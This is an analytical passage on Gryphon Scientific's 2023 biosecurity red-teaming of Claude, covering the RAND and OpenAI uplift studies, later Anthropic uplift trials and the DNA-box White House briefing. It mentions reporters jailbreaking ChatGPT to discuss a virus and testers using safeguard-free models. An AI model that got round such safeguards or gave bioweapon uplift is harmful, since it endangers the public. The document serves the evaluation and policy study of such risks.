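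The secrecy also prevents outsiders from running the same questions on a newer model, so Gryphon's 2023 result can't serve as a public baseline for measuring progress, although the developers may have used it as one internally. The later evidence comes from other tests with different questions, and shows only that Casagrande's general expectation was sound.

Gryphon and Anthropic could have published more with little risk. They could have given the exact number of questions, the share that each model answered correctly, the agreement between markers and the gap between older and newer versions without revealing any questions. SecureBio now publishes scores for models from many companies. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, proposes three levels of disclosure to give the public some information while limiting the danger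 that a report on misuse will encourage or assist it. No such scheme existed in 2023, and the public received the conclusions with almost none of the numbers behind them.

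## The White House briefing of spring 2023

Three months before Anthropic published anything about the tests, Casagrande described them to federal officials in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. He brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes with the ingredients of a pathogen that might cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The ingredients were pieces of synthetic DNA, which could not infect anyone in that form. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who had long warned about the misuse of synthetic biology, helped obtain them.

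Casagrande told the officials that chatbots could help terrorists choose a biological agent and get the materials for it, and that AI might soon help design more dangerous ones. Companies that sell synthetic DNA differ in how carefully they check their customers. Bloomberg's Riley Griffin said the chatbots' advice on buying materials worried Casagrande even more than their scientific answers and led him to put together the box, which he called a stunt.

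In April 2023 Anthropic's first project was at most half finished, so Casagrande was presenting interim findings.

### Two versions of the story

Bloomberg published its feature and podcast on August 2, 2024. The chemistry blogger Chemjobber, in *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), quotes the feature's main passages on how the box came about. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, April 2026) gives a different version. It does not name Casagrande or Gryphon, but it almost certainly describes the same event, since it also mentions Esvelt, a box of test tubes and a White House meeting in 2023.

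| Point | Bloomberg, 2024 | The New York Times, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Claude | ChatGPT |
| Who questioned it | Casagrande's team | Esvelt |
| Who bought the DNA | Esvelt, at Casagrande's request | Does not say |
| Who filled the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who took it to the meeting | Casagrande | An unnamed colleague of Esvelt's |
| Anthropic's part | Hired Casagrande and left him free to brief the government | None mentioned |

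The two versions agree on who carried the box if the unnamed colleague was Casagrande. They conflict on who filled it, though Esvelt could have prepared the tubes and Casagrande put them in their final container.

The disagreement over which chatbot was used is harder to reconcile. In Bloomberg's version, Claude suggested several pathogens, Casagrande chose one, and Claude gave tips on buying the DNA. In the Times' version, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help assemble a pathogen, and it told him which raw materials to buy. Both could be true if Gryphon's team chose the pathogen from Claude's suggestions and Esvelt then asked ChatGPT his own questions. Bloomberg's feature also mentions ChatGPT, but only as an example of the tools that Casagrande warned about. Neither man appears to have publicly explained the difference.

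Each publication gives the central role to the scientist it was writing about. Griffin talked to officials who attended, but they could know only what they saw and what Casagrande told them, so they were better witnesses to the box than to the chatbot conversations weeks earlier. Esvelt would know which chatbot he used, but the Times told his story three years later. It saw transcripts of many of his other conversations but does not mention one from 2023. Its reporters used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss the virus from the demonstration, but they did so in 2026, so the result does not show what ChatGPT told Esvelt in 2023.

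The discrepancy affects what the demonstration proved, because an ordinary user might not have been able to get the advice from the non-public version of Claude that Anthropic gave its testers, whereas anyone with an account might have gotten it from the ordinary ChatGPT. Esvelt has consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has said what kind of access he had at the time, so even if he used ChatGPT, it may not have been the public version.

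Later retellings do not help settle the matter. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* repeats the Times' version without adding evidence. The Times wrote that Esvelt "helped craft" the demonstration, so he may have had a partner. Ynet dropped that phrase, which makes it seem that Esvelt organized the demonstration alone.

Anthropic's role also remains partly unclear. Bloomberg's feature says the company left Casagrande free to brief the government on his findings. This does not show that Anthropic suggested the box, paid for the DNA or knew about it beforehand. Casagrande did not mention the briefing in his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum.

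### What the box could show

An AI developer can help keep a would-be attacker from obtaining the contents of such a box by stopping its chatbot from giving the advice, and a DNA seller can help by refusing the order. Casagrande's demonstration proved, with a single case, that a chatbot's advice could lead to the purchase of real material.

One successful purchase does not show how often such attempts would work. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The buyer was also unusual. Griffin explained that careful sellers try to find out who is ordering and why, and they would expect to approve a customer like an established MIT scientist. The purchase therefore revealed little about whether a stranger with no laboratory could have made it.

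The people involved were also specialists. They could have worked out what to buy without a chatbot, so the demonstration did not measure how much the chatbot helped them. Casagrande conceded in December 2023 that red teaming alone could not show whether a chatbot's knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or a library would serve just as well.

The largest gap is between the tubes and a working virus. The box supplied DNA, but no equipment or laboratory. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to fine clocks and asked the Times whether an amateur could take apart a Swiss watch and put it back together. Raj Panjabi, who worked on biosecurity at the White House in 2023, made the same distinction more than three years after the briefing. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) wrote that a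 model that can write a protocol for creating a pathogen "is not a person who can create it." He thought AI had not yet removed the need for DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

Even a finished virus might not be an effective weapon. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Semafor in 2023 that virologists could not reliably predict the effect of each new COVID-19 strain, although scientists worldwide had studied the disease intensively. An attacker with a new pathogen would know much less about its effects.

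### The complaint that it fooled non-scientists

The blogger Chemjobber responded to Bloomberg's feature, "God it's easy to fool non-scientists." Chemjobber thought Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant, which also contain DNA, and announced that he could build a deadly virus from that. Chemjobber also thought university libraries and obscure veterinary collections were probably much more useful to an attacker than a chatbot.

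The comparison with a steak is funny but goes too far. The risk from synthetic DNA depends on its sequence, which the customer chooses. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from a research center at Georgetown University, notes that scientists can reconstruct some viruses completely from their DNA or RNA. Nobody can reconstruct a virus from the DNA in a steak. Chemjobber was right, though, that a tube of DNA looks more frightening than it is to someone who doesn't know how much work remains. Bloomberg's feature told readers that the materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work. It is unknown whether Casagrande explained this as clearly at the briefing.

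It is also unclear how many of the officials were non-scientists, because no public account lists who attended. The White House did have specialists in biological threats in 2023, and Panjabi is a physician.

Casagrande does not seem to have answered Chemjobber. Speaking to Semafor nine months before the blog post, he defended his concern by saying the models were developing extremely fast and had more scientific knowledge than he had expected. That addresses the charge that chatbots are useless, but not the charge that the box was theater. Griffin offered a reply to the point about libraries when she said researchers had told her the chatbot was good at brainstorming and could offer ideas they did not already have. A library is less help to someone who doesn't know what to look for, but this reply rests only on the researchers' impressions.

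Some scientists who wanted lighter regulation of AI still accepted Casagrande's argument that sellers of synthetic DNA should check orders. Griffin described a letter in which 174 academics said that the benefits of AI in their research far outweighed the potential for harm, but also pledged to buy synthetic DNA only from reliable providers.

### Influence on the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, about six months after the briefing. Section 4.4(b) called for a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) followed the next April and made safeguards mandatory for purchases under federally funded programs.

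Bloomberg's podcast moves directly from the briefing to the order, which suggests that one caused the other. Griffin said her reporting suggested that "these initial briefings" were the start of a massive government effort to think about biological risk in a new way. She had talked to people inside the government, so her view is stronger evidence than the timing alone. But she learned of the briefing from officials who remembered it well enough to mention it to a reporter. Officials who had forgotten it, or had already planned to act, would have been less likely to bring it up.

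The government's later reasoning resembles Casagrande's. In May 2024 Biden's homeland security adviser gave a speech on bioterrorism and AI, published as *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security* (Sherwood-Randall, 2024). She warned that chatbots might let more people with little scientific training manipulate biology. She said attackers would still have to turn computer-generated designs into physical things, which often starts with gene synthesis. The box illustrated the same step. Sherwood-Randall did not mention the briefing, Casagrande or Gryphon. Her examples were a Japanese cult's attacks in the 1990s and the laboratory synthesis of horsepox virus in 2017, and both predate chatbots.

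The idea of screening was also much older than the briefing. According to CSET, biosecurity experts, including the NSABB, had for decades recommended mandatory screening. The health department had issued voluntary guidelines in 2010 and updated them in 2023. Gryphon had supported federal guidance for gene synthesis companies by 2015, so any influence it had on the rules may owe more to that work than to the box. The order also had a source in Congress. *Brownley Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from Congresswoman Julia Brownley's office, quotes her as saying that the order advanced measures from her Securing Gene Synthesis Act.

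There is better evidence that the RAND Corporation influenced the order. A September 13, 2024 letter to its chief executive, Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), says he had openly acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft it. The letter is hostile, and a RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Politico reported a larger role. Even by the spokesperson's account, RAND contributed to the text, and nobody has shown that Casagrande did. Gryphon's findings could have reached the drafters through its joint experiment with RAND, but there is no evidence that they did.

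Officials could well have adopted a rule on DNA screening without the briefing. Casagrande may have made the issue more urgent, or helped persuade them to put the rule in an order about AI rather than in a separate policy on biology. Both are plausible, and a drafter's recollection or an internal memo could confirm them, but the only effect documented so far is that the briefing impressed some of the people who saw it.

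### The screening rules since then

The Trump administration revoked the 2023 order. Its May 2025 order suspending funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again tied federal money to DNA screening, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. In its AI Action Plan, the administration then proposed to enforce the requirement instead of relying on institutions to declare that they comply. But in August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the administration had delayed replacing Biden's directives and had cast doubt on the 2024 screening policy. Three former officials told the newspaper that at times nobody at the White House had worked solely on biosecurity.

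In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials asked Congress to require screening and recordkeeping, in a letter described in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Panjabi wrote that, as of October, a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January. He listed events that should trigger government action, including an order to a DNA company for a dangerous AI-generated sequence. Casagrande's box came close to that in 2023, although Bloomberg reported that the chatbot had suggested a pathogen rather than designed a new one.

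## Comparison studies and later evaluations, 2023 to 2026

Casagrande conceded that Gryphon's tests of Claude could not show whether a chatbot would help an attacker more than a search engine would. Gryphon also helped with two studies of 2023 models that did make this comparison. The RAND Corporation led one and OpenAI led the other, and both published their results in early 2024.

### The RAND study

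In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of three to act as attackers and plan a biological attack, only on paper. Of the 45 participants, 27 came from RAND and 18 from Gryphon.

The main experiment had twelve teams. RAND wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team could use only the internet. The other two could also use a chatbot, either "LLM A" or "LLM B", which RAND did not identify. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

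Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans. Two worked for RAND and two for Gryphon. They rated biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After scoring separately, they met for two days. For each plan, the specialists with the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and everyone then gave a final score.

RAND combined the two ratings into a viability score:

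Viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalizes plans with uneven ratings. A plan rated 3 and 3 scores 3, while one rated 5 and 1 scores only 2.2, even though both have the same ordinary average. This is appropriate because an attack will fail if its biology fails, even if its logistics are good.

The table shows how far the teams with a chatbot scored above or below the teams without one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

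| Rating | Both chatbots | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | −0.75 (p = 0.37) | −0.50 (p = 0.68) | −1.00 (p = 0.22) |
| Operational feasibility | +0.31 (p = 0.41) | +0.88 (p = 0.14) | −0.25 (p = 0.56) |
| Viability | −0.22 (p = 0.64) | +0.12 (p = 0.87) | −0.56 (p = 0.25) |

None of these differences is significant, and no team produced a satisfactory plan. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023.

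The viability result has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The data are therefore consistent with the chatbots having made the plans noticeably worse or noticeably better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they could detect only a change of about one point and would need a sample ten times larger to detect a difference of 0.22.

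The makeup of the teams seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. RAND added three teams with chatbots to one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they finished last and third from last among all 15 teams. The third was expert in using chatbots and received the highest score, 5.24, but its result came mainly from careful reading of published gain-of-function research, not from the chatbot. Its plan also did not go through the two-day meeting, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the team behind the next-best one, which scored 5.11.

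Safeguards probably also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. The experts who tested Claude for Anthropic had used a version without the usual restrictions, so they could find dangerous knowledge in a model that, with those restrictions, would have been of little use to a RAND team.

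RAND's press release went further than the study, stating that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be overstated because the study examined only planning. The study's small sample is another reason for caution.

### Why Casagrande reported a different result

Casagrande told the senators in December 2023 that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one. He said there was no significant difference in the science, and called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. The final report, published the following month, gives an operational advantage of 0.31 points that could easily be due to chance. Neither Casagrande nor RAND appears to have explained the discrepancy.

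Casagrande may have had only one of the chatbots in mind. He wrote that some teams had "a frontier LLM," in the singular, and the 0.88-point gain with LLM A is the largest in the results. The team with LLM A matched or beat the internet-only team on operations in all four scenarios, but comparing the two teams within each scenario gives a p-value of about 0.10, which still doesn't meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

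He may also have seen earlier scores. The two-day meeting changed the ratings by more than the operational difference in the final results. If the discussion lowered the ratings of the teams with chatbots more than those of the other teams, it could have reduced any advantage the chatbot teams had in the first round of marking.

He is less likely to have meant "significantly" in the everyday sense of "a lot," because in the same sentence he said the scientific parts of the plans were "not significantly different," even though the final biological ratings were 0.75 points lower with a chatbot. The three extra teams do not explain his claim either, since including them reduces the average operational advantage to 0.23 points.

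The final report is the better evidence because it gives the scores and tests behind its conclusion. Casagrande was right to warn that the finding was preliminary, but the senators still received a stronger claim than the finished study supported.

Casagrande also suggested that the models might not have helped with the science because they make too many errors for a plan with many steps, or because the researchers may not have known how to use them well. RAND's results partly support the first explanation, since teams using LLM B complained about inconsistent answers. They support the second less, because the team most skilled in using chatbots relied mainly on other sources. He did not mention refusals, which appear from RAND's chat logs to have been a large part of the problem with LLM A.

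### The OpenAI study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a much larger study, with 100 participants who worked individually instead of in teams. Half were experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and half were student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts given GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the student-level participants had the standard version with its safeguards.

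Gryphon's specialists wrote the study's five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and the rubrics for marking them. Each task involved a different biological agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. The firm also trained the participants, and Casagrande was one of the study's 13 authors.

A virologist from Gryphon marked the answers, a second outside expert confirmed the marks, and OpenAI then checked them with software. The human markers did not know which participants had used GPT-4. They scored accuracy, completeness and innovation, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Participants who missed an early step received no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it.

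With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. GPT-4 did not save time, and innovation scores were low with or without it. The gain in completeness may partly reflect longer answers, because people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but the experts also had the unrestricted model. The study therefore cannot show whether they gained more because of their training or because GPT-4 refused fewer of their questions. This limits how far the result counts against the fear that chatbots mainly help beginners.

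OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this depended on how many comparisons it corrected for. It compared the groups on every measure and every task, and five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. To reduce that chance, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a p-value would have to be below 0.001 to count as significant.

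OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had been the only comparison. That strengthens the evidence only if OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the results. Choosing it afterward would bring back the higher risk of a false positive that the correction was meant to reduce.

OpenAI also argued that, for a warning system, avoiding missed dangers matters more than avoiding false alarms. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence, especially in a study this small. With 25 people in each group, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, the effect would have to be more than 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

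OpenAI treated an accuracy score of at least 8 as a cause for greater concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4, but the increases were not statistically significant. Even a firmly established increase would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. It also found more hazardous information on the open internet than it had expected, which left less for GPT-4 to add.

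OpenAI suggested that its results differed from RAND's because it used an unrestricted model, more participants, different scoring, and shorter tasks done by individuals. But the results are fairly close. RAND's confidence interval includes the students' gain and only just excludes the experts', although the scales are not directly comparable. Together, the studies suggest that 2023 models gave people at most a modest advantage in planning on paper.

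### What later trials have found

Trials with newer models have found larger effects. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its latest model had given novices some help in a small experiment, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released that May, by giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic reported that people with an unrestricted Claude scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than people with only the internet. In a 2026 virology trial, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to notes on Anthropic's evaluations titled *Section 2*. People using that model averaged 4.3 critical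 failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

These trials used small groups, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had frustrated RAND's teams, so part of the contrast with 2023 comes from the study design. Still, critical failures fell from one Claude model to the next, which the removal of safeguards does not explain.

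There is less evidence about practical work. In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory tasks and saw no benefit from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts thought. The trial was too small and its tasks too simple to settle that question, and Anthropic joined in sponsoring a larger laboratory study. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models had far surpassed PhD-level expertise on its chemistry and biology questions, but those questions do not measure what a person can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

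### Misuse scenarios and "Red Lines"

The comparisons tested whether a model helped, but for its second Anthropic project, Gryphon held workshops with biosecurity experts to identify which kinds of help the company should prevent. Casagrande's team asked the experts which forms of misuse were dangerous and which gaps in knowledge were preventing them, since a future model might fill those gaps.

The experts considered scenarios beyond weapons meant to kill people, including the collapse of an ecosystem, damage to the biotechnology economy, and the disruption of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. They also considered whether a model could reconstruct information removed from sensitive scientific documents.

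Such a list helps a developer decide where to look, but it is based on opinion and does not show how likely each scenario is. A longer list could also lead a model trained to be wary of these subjects to refuse ordinary questions from ecologists and laboratory managers.

In her October 2023 slides, Rush described two further products that Gryphon was developing. The first was panels of questions on general biology and biological warfare, to measure what models could do and predict what later ones could do. The second was "Red Lines," levels of capability at which the risk of misuse would probably outweigh the benefits to science and society. AI companies were to use them to guide the development and testing of future models.

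Setting a red line requires deciding how much harm a given test score implies and weighing that harm against the good the same model could do. OpenAI's difficulty in interpreting its own results three months later shows how hard it is to infer harm from a score. Gryphon does not appear to have published its red lines, so it is unclear whether any developer adopted them or how Gryphon weighed harms against benefits.

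Rush listed the clients as three leading developers, the US government and the government of an unnamed G7 country. Anthropic and OpenAI were presumably two of the developers, and the third remains unidentified.

### Work for the British government

The G7 country was probably the United Kingdom. Its Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a government team set up to evaluate advanced models, named Gryphon as a partner in a progress report on October 30, six days after the date on Rush's slides. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) had reported ten days earlier that Gryphon and two other firms would study how AI can improve human capabilities in specialized fields.

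Procurement records support the match. Contracts Finder (2023), the British government's register of contracts, lists a £52,776 contract with Gryphon that ran from September 21 to November 20, 2023, so it was active when Rush presented her slides. Its stated subject was the potential of language models to drive rapid progress in the life sciences, which concerns their benefits at least as much as their misuse. Rush said Gryphon's project weighed both. She did not name the country, however, so the identification remains an inference.

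Gryphon then received a larger contract for 12 weeks of work supporting the UK AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's successor. Contracts Finder (2024) lists the contract's final value as £392,487, or about $502,000, after an extension in March 2024. By comparison, NIH had awarded $1.1 million for the whole 2015 assessment. Testing language models had become a substantial business for Gryphon within about a year of its first project for Anthropic.

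### The sale to Deloitte

The British contract ended on April 8, 2024. On April 29, Deloitte (2024) announced that Deloitte Consulting had acquired substantially all of Gryphon's assets, without disclosing a price. Gryphon's scientists, programmers and policy specialists were to join Deloitte Consulting. Deloitte described Gryphon as a leader in AI safety, especially in understanding how AI could change biological and chemical threats, but it also wanted the firm's expertise in public health, laboratory safety and emergency planning. Casagrande said the move would further Gryphon's mission.

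After the sale, Deloitte's name appears in Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on its models' abilities and risks. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described 33 questions about biological weapons written by Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity. Anthropic did not say whether those staff had come from Gryphon, but they probably had, since it collected human answers for comparison in the summer of 2024, only months after the purchase.

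These human answers provided a baseline, which Gryphon had not published for its 2023 rubric. They came from novices with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in a relevant field, and experts with relevant doctorates. Outside experts then marked the models' answers against a rubric for each question. Anthropic's threshold for concern was a model matching or beating the human experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27 of the 33.

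Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions, and two earlier models had beaten them on 18. The one-question drop means little because the standard error is about three questions. Anthropic also considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

Deloitte also graded the plans in the Opus 4 uplift trial, according to the Future of Life Institute. Opus 4 did no better than its predecessors on Deloitte's questions and remained far below the threshold, yet people who used it in the trial wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. A set of questions can therefore fail to measure help that matters in practice, such as organizing information or finding the weak point in a plan.

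### Virology tasks with Signature Science

Anthropic also gave its models long virology tasks that required them to design genetic sequences and laboratory procedures. SecureBio developed these tasks with Deloitte and Signature Science, which was Gryphon's subcontractor on the 2015 assessment, according to *SecureBio*, a page of notes on the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

In 2025 Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other, which increased Anthropic's concern. Both scores count only the best of five attempts, so they overstate how much the model would help a user who cannot tell which attempt is best.

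Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also includes long-form virology tasks, and Anthropic was still using them for Mythos Preview in April 2026. By then the models it compared scored between 0.79 and 1.00. Because these scores were so close to the maximum, the tasks had become more useful for confirming that a model was capable than for comparing strong models.

Deloitte was still visibly involved three years after Gryphon began testing Claude. It is unclear whether Deloitte also helped test the models Anthropic released later in 2026.

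## What the biodefense background contributed to the testing

Neither Gryphon nor Anthropic has said publicly that the tests of Claude borrowed anything from the 2015 assessment. The argument that they did rests on similarities between the two projects, but anyone given the job might have approached it the same way. The table compares five features. "Documented influence" would mean that a participant or a document connects the two projects on that feature. "Resemblance" means the features match but nobody has connected them, and "conjecture" means even the match is loose.

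| Feature | 2015 assessment | 2023 work for Anthropic | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm split into stages | Infection, escape from local control, global outbreak | Seven subjects on the path to a weapon | Resemblance |
| What information adds for people of different skill | New results compared with published methods, then with the abilities of hostile groups | Help for experienced scientists and for people with less training | Resemblance |
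| Repeated sampling | Many random runs of an accident model | Each question asked at least ten times | Conjecture |
| Expert opinion | Interviews with 86 people | Workshops with more than 20 experts | Resemblance |
| Sensitive detail withheld | Data on individual laboratories | Questions, answers and scores | Resemblance |

None of the five is a documented influence, but the public record does show a connection through people. Casagrande was the principal investigator of the 2015 assessment, and the staff who worked on language models had decades of experience in biosecurity, according to his *Written Statement* (2023). He did not name them, so it is unclear how many of the 14 Gryphon employees assigned to the 2015 assessment also tested Claude.

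### How close the similarities are

The stages in the 2015 accident model are events through which an outbreak can progress without anyone intending it, while those in the 2023 rubric are tasks that a person has to complete. Gryphon multiplied the probabilities of the 2015 stages to estimate a risk, but has published no such calculation for Claude.

The security half of the 2015 assessment is a closer match because it also dealt with deliberate acts. Casagrande showed the NSABB a grid of seven types of attacker, from foreign intelligence services to lone insiders, and twelve types of hostile act. His team marked the combinations that had happened before and built scenarios from the plausible ones. But the grid sorted attackers by who they were and what they might do to a laboratory, not by the knowledge they would need, which the rubric tested.

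The biodefense work and the chatbot testing are most alike in examining what information adds to people's existing abilities. In May 2015 Casagrande said that his team would first ask what hostile groups could already do with existing agents and publications, then what gain-of-function research would add, and finally how much skill and money the groups would need to use that research. Gryphon Scientific prepared questions for intelligence and law enforcement officials about whether any non-state group could modify a virus, and how long such a group would keep trying. Eight years later Casagrande described the chatbots' help separately for experienced scientists and for people with less training. Rush wrote in October 2023 that a joint experiment would examine misuse by adversaries "with different knowledge backgrounds."

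Even here, the 2015 assessment may not be the source. Gryphon's 2019 study of how laboratory techniques spread graded skill on a four-step scale, which is closer than the 2015 grid to the way Casagrande discussed chatbot users.

Gryphon still asked what information adds, but it also had to abandon part of its 2015 reasoning. In that assessment, the team treated an information risk as already realized once someone had published a method. Applying this rule strictly to chatbots would have made most of the testing pointless, since developers train the models largely on public text. Casagrande had softened the rule slightly by flagging published methods that required skill in molecular biology. By the time of the OpenAI study, according to OpenAI, Gryphon was training participants to treat their answers as sensitive even if they came from open sources.

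Repeated sampling is the weakest of the five similarities. The random runs in 2015 represented Gryphon's uncertainty about laboratories. Gryphon could not have learned more about how often people spill things by adding runs, because the range for that input came from elsewhere. Asking a chatbot the same question again measures randomness in the chatbot, so each extra answer improves the estimate. Casagrande gave that randomness as his reason for repeating the questions and did not mention earlier work. Staff used to thinking in distributions may have seen the need for repetition sooner, but that is a guess.

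The workshops were part of Gryphon's second project for Anthropic, so they cannot have shaped the first tests. Experts in the workshops gave opinions about what could go wrong, whereas in most of the 2015 interviews the team asked researchers for facts, such as how often they ran an experiment and how much virus they kept. The 2015 interviews with security officials were more similar to the workshops, since the team sent those officials a draft list of threats in advance and asked them to correct it, which is common practice among consultants in many fields.

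Gryphon protected different kinds of sensitive material in the two projects. In 2015 the team promised laboratories that it would publish only pooled ranges, while admitting that the raw data "would exist in some form somewhere." The methods were public, and Casagrande showed a table of which modifications already had published methods and which did not. In the Claude testing, Gryphon and Anthropic withheld the test itself.

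### Baselines, benefits and public scrutiny

The 2015 assessment compared every modified virus with a natural one. The first published account of the Claude tests contains no comparable measurement. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "evaluate a baseline of risk," by which it meant a starting level for judging later models. It listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Gryphon's test of simulated older models did include a comparison, but that comparison could show only that chatbots were improving.

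The missing information was how much a model adds to what a person could find with an ordinary search. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 36 of 40 questions correctly adds little if a person could find 34 of those answers by searching, but a great deal if the person could find only 10.

Gryphon already had a method that would have helped separate these cases. In 2015 its staff searched the literature for each modification to see whether a method for it had been published. They could have done the same for each question in the rubric, at far less cost than an experiment with human participants. This would have identified the questions on which the model offered nothing new, though it would not have shown how easily a novice could find or understand the answers. Nobody has said whether Gryphon did this privately.

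The first account of the Claude tests also contains no assessment of benefits, although Gryphon had continued to work on that subject after 2015. In 2022 it drafted six yes-or-no questions for estimating the greatest possible public health benefit of a pathogen research project, according to Pandora Report. The questions were for reviewers who did not specialize in the research, and the answers depended heavily on whether the pathogen was circulating or likely to circulate. Gryphon never finished the work, and the questions would not have suited a chatbot, which people use for much more than research on one pathogen.

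The simplest explanation for the omission is that NIH wanted an assessment of both risks and benefits, while Anthropic wanted red teaming, which tests only for harm. Rush wrote that Gryphon's wider work on language models "weighs the risks versus potential benefits," and the proposed "Red Lines" depended on that judgment. The criticism therefore applies to the first tests and what Anthropic published about them, not to everything Gryphon did in 2023.

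The two projects also differed in how much outsiders could check. The 2015 assessment was public, and Casagrande told the National Academies symposium that the full report and all its supporting materials were on the firm's website. Klotz recalculated the risk of a pandemic using only one chapter of the report. Another reader's point about immunity led Gryphon to change its ranking of natural viruses.

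Outsiders caught at least one important mistake in Gryphon's earlier work. They cannot correct the Claude tests in the same way because the rubric is unpublished, though there may be good reasons to keep it secret.

### Other explanations for the design

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 are the best comparison from the same period. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, six months before Gryphon started its work on language models, so Gryphon's work could not have influenced the early stages of that testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), more than 50 people took part, chosen for their research or experience in fields that included chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. They were a mixed group of researchers and industry professionals rather than the staff of one biodefense contractor, although the comparison is imperfect because some may have done government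 work.

*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do ...* (Gaulkin, 2023) describes tests of GPT-4 that shared several features with Gryphon's work. The testers examined whether the model could help people "develop, acquire, or disperse" weapons, a rough division into stages. They used early versions with fewer safeguards. They concluded that a main danger was the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to non-experts, so they too considered how information helps people with different levels of skill. OpenAI published few specific examples related to weapons. Sarah Shoker, a research scientist at the company, said the aim was "informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors."

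Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, told Gaulkin that she had tried to find out whether it was much more dangerous than "say, Google." Gryphon had asked the same question about published research in 2015. Kahn studies the risk of unintended conflict between countries and was not there to test biology, so thinking of the question evidently doesn't require experience with gain-of-function research.

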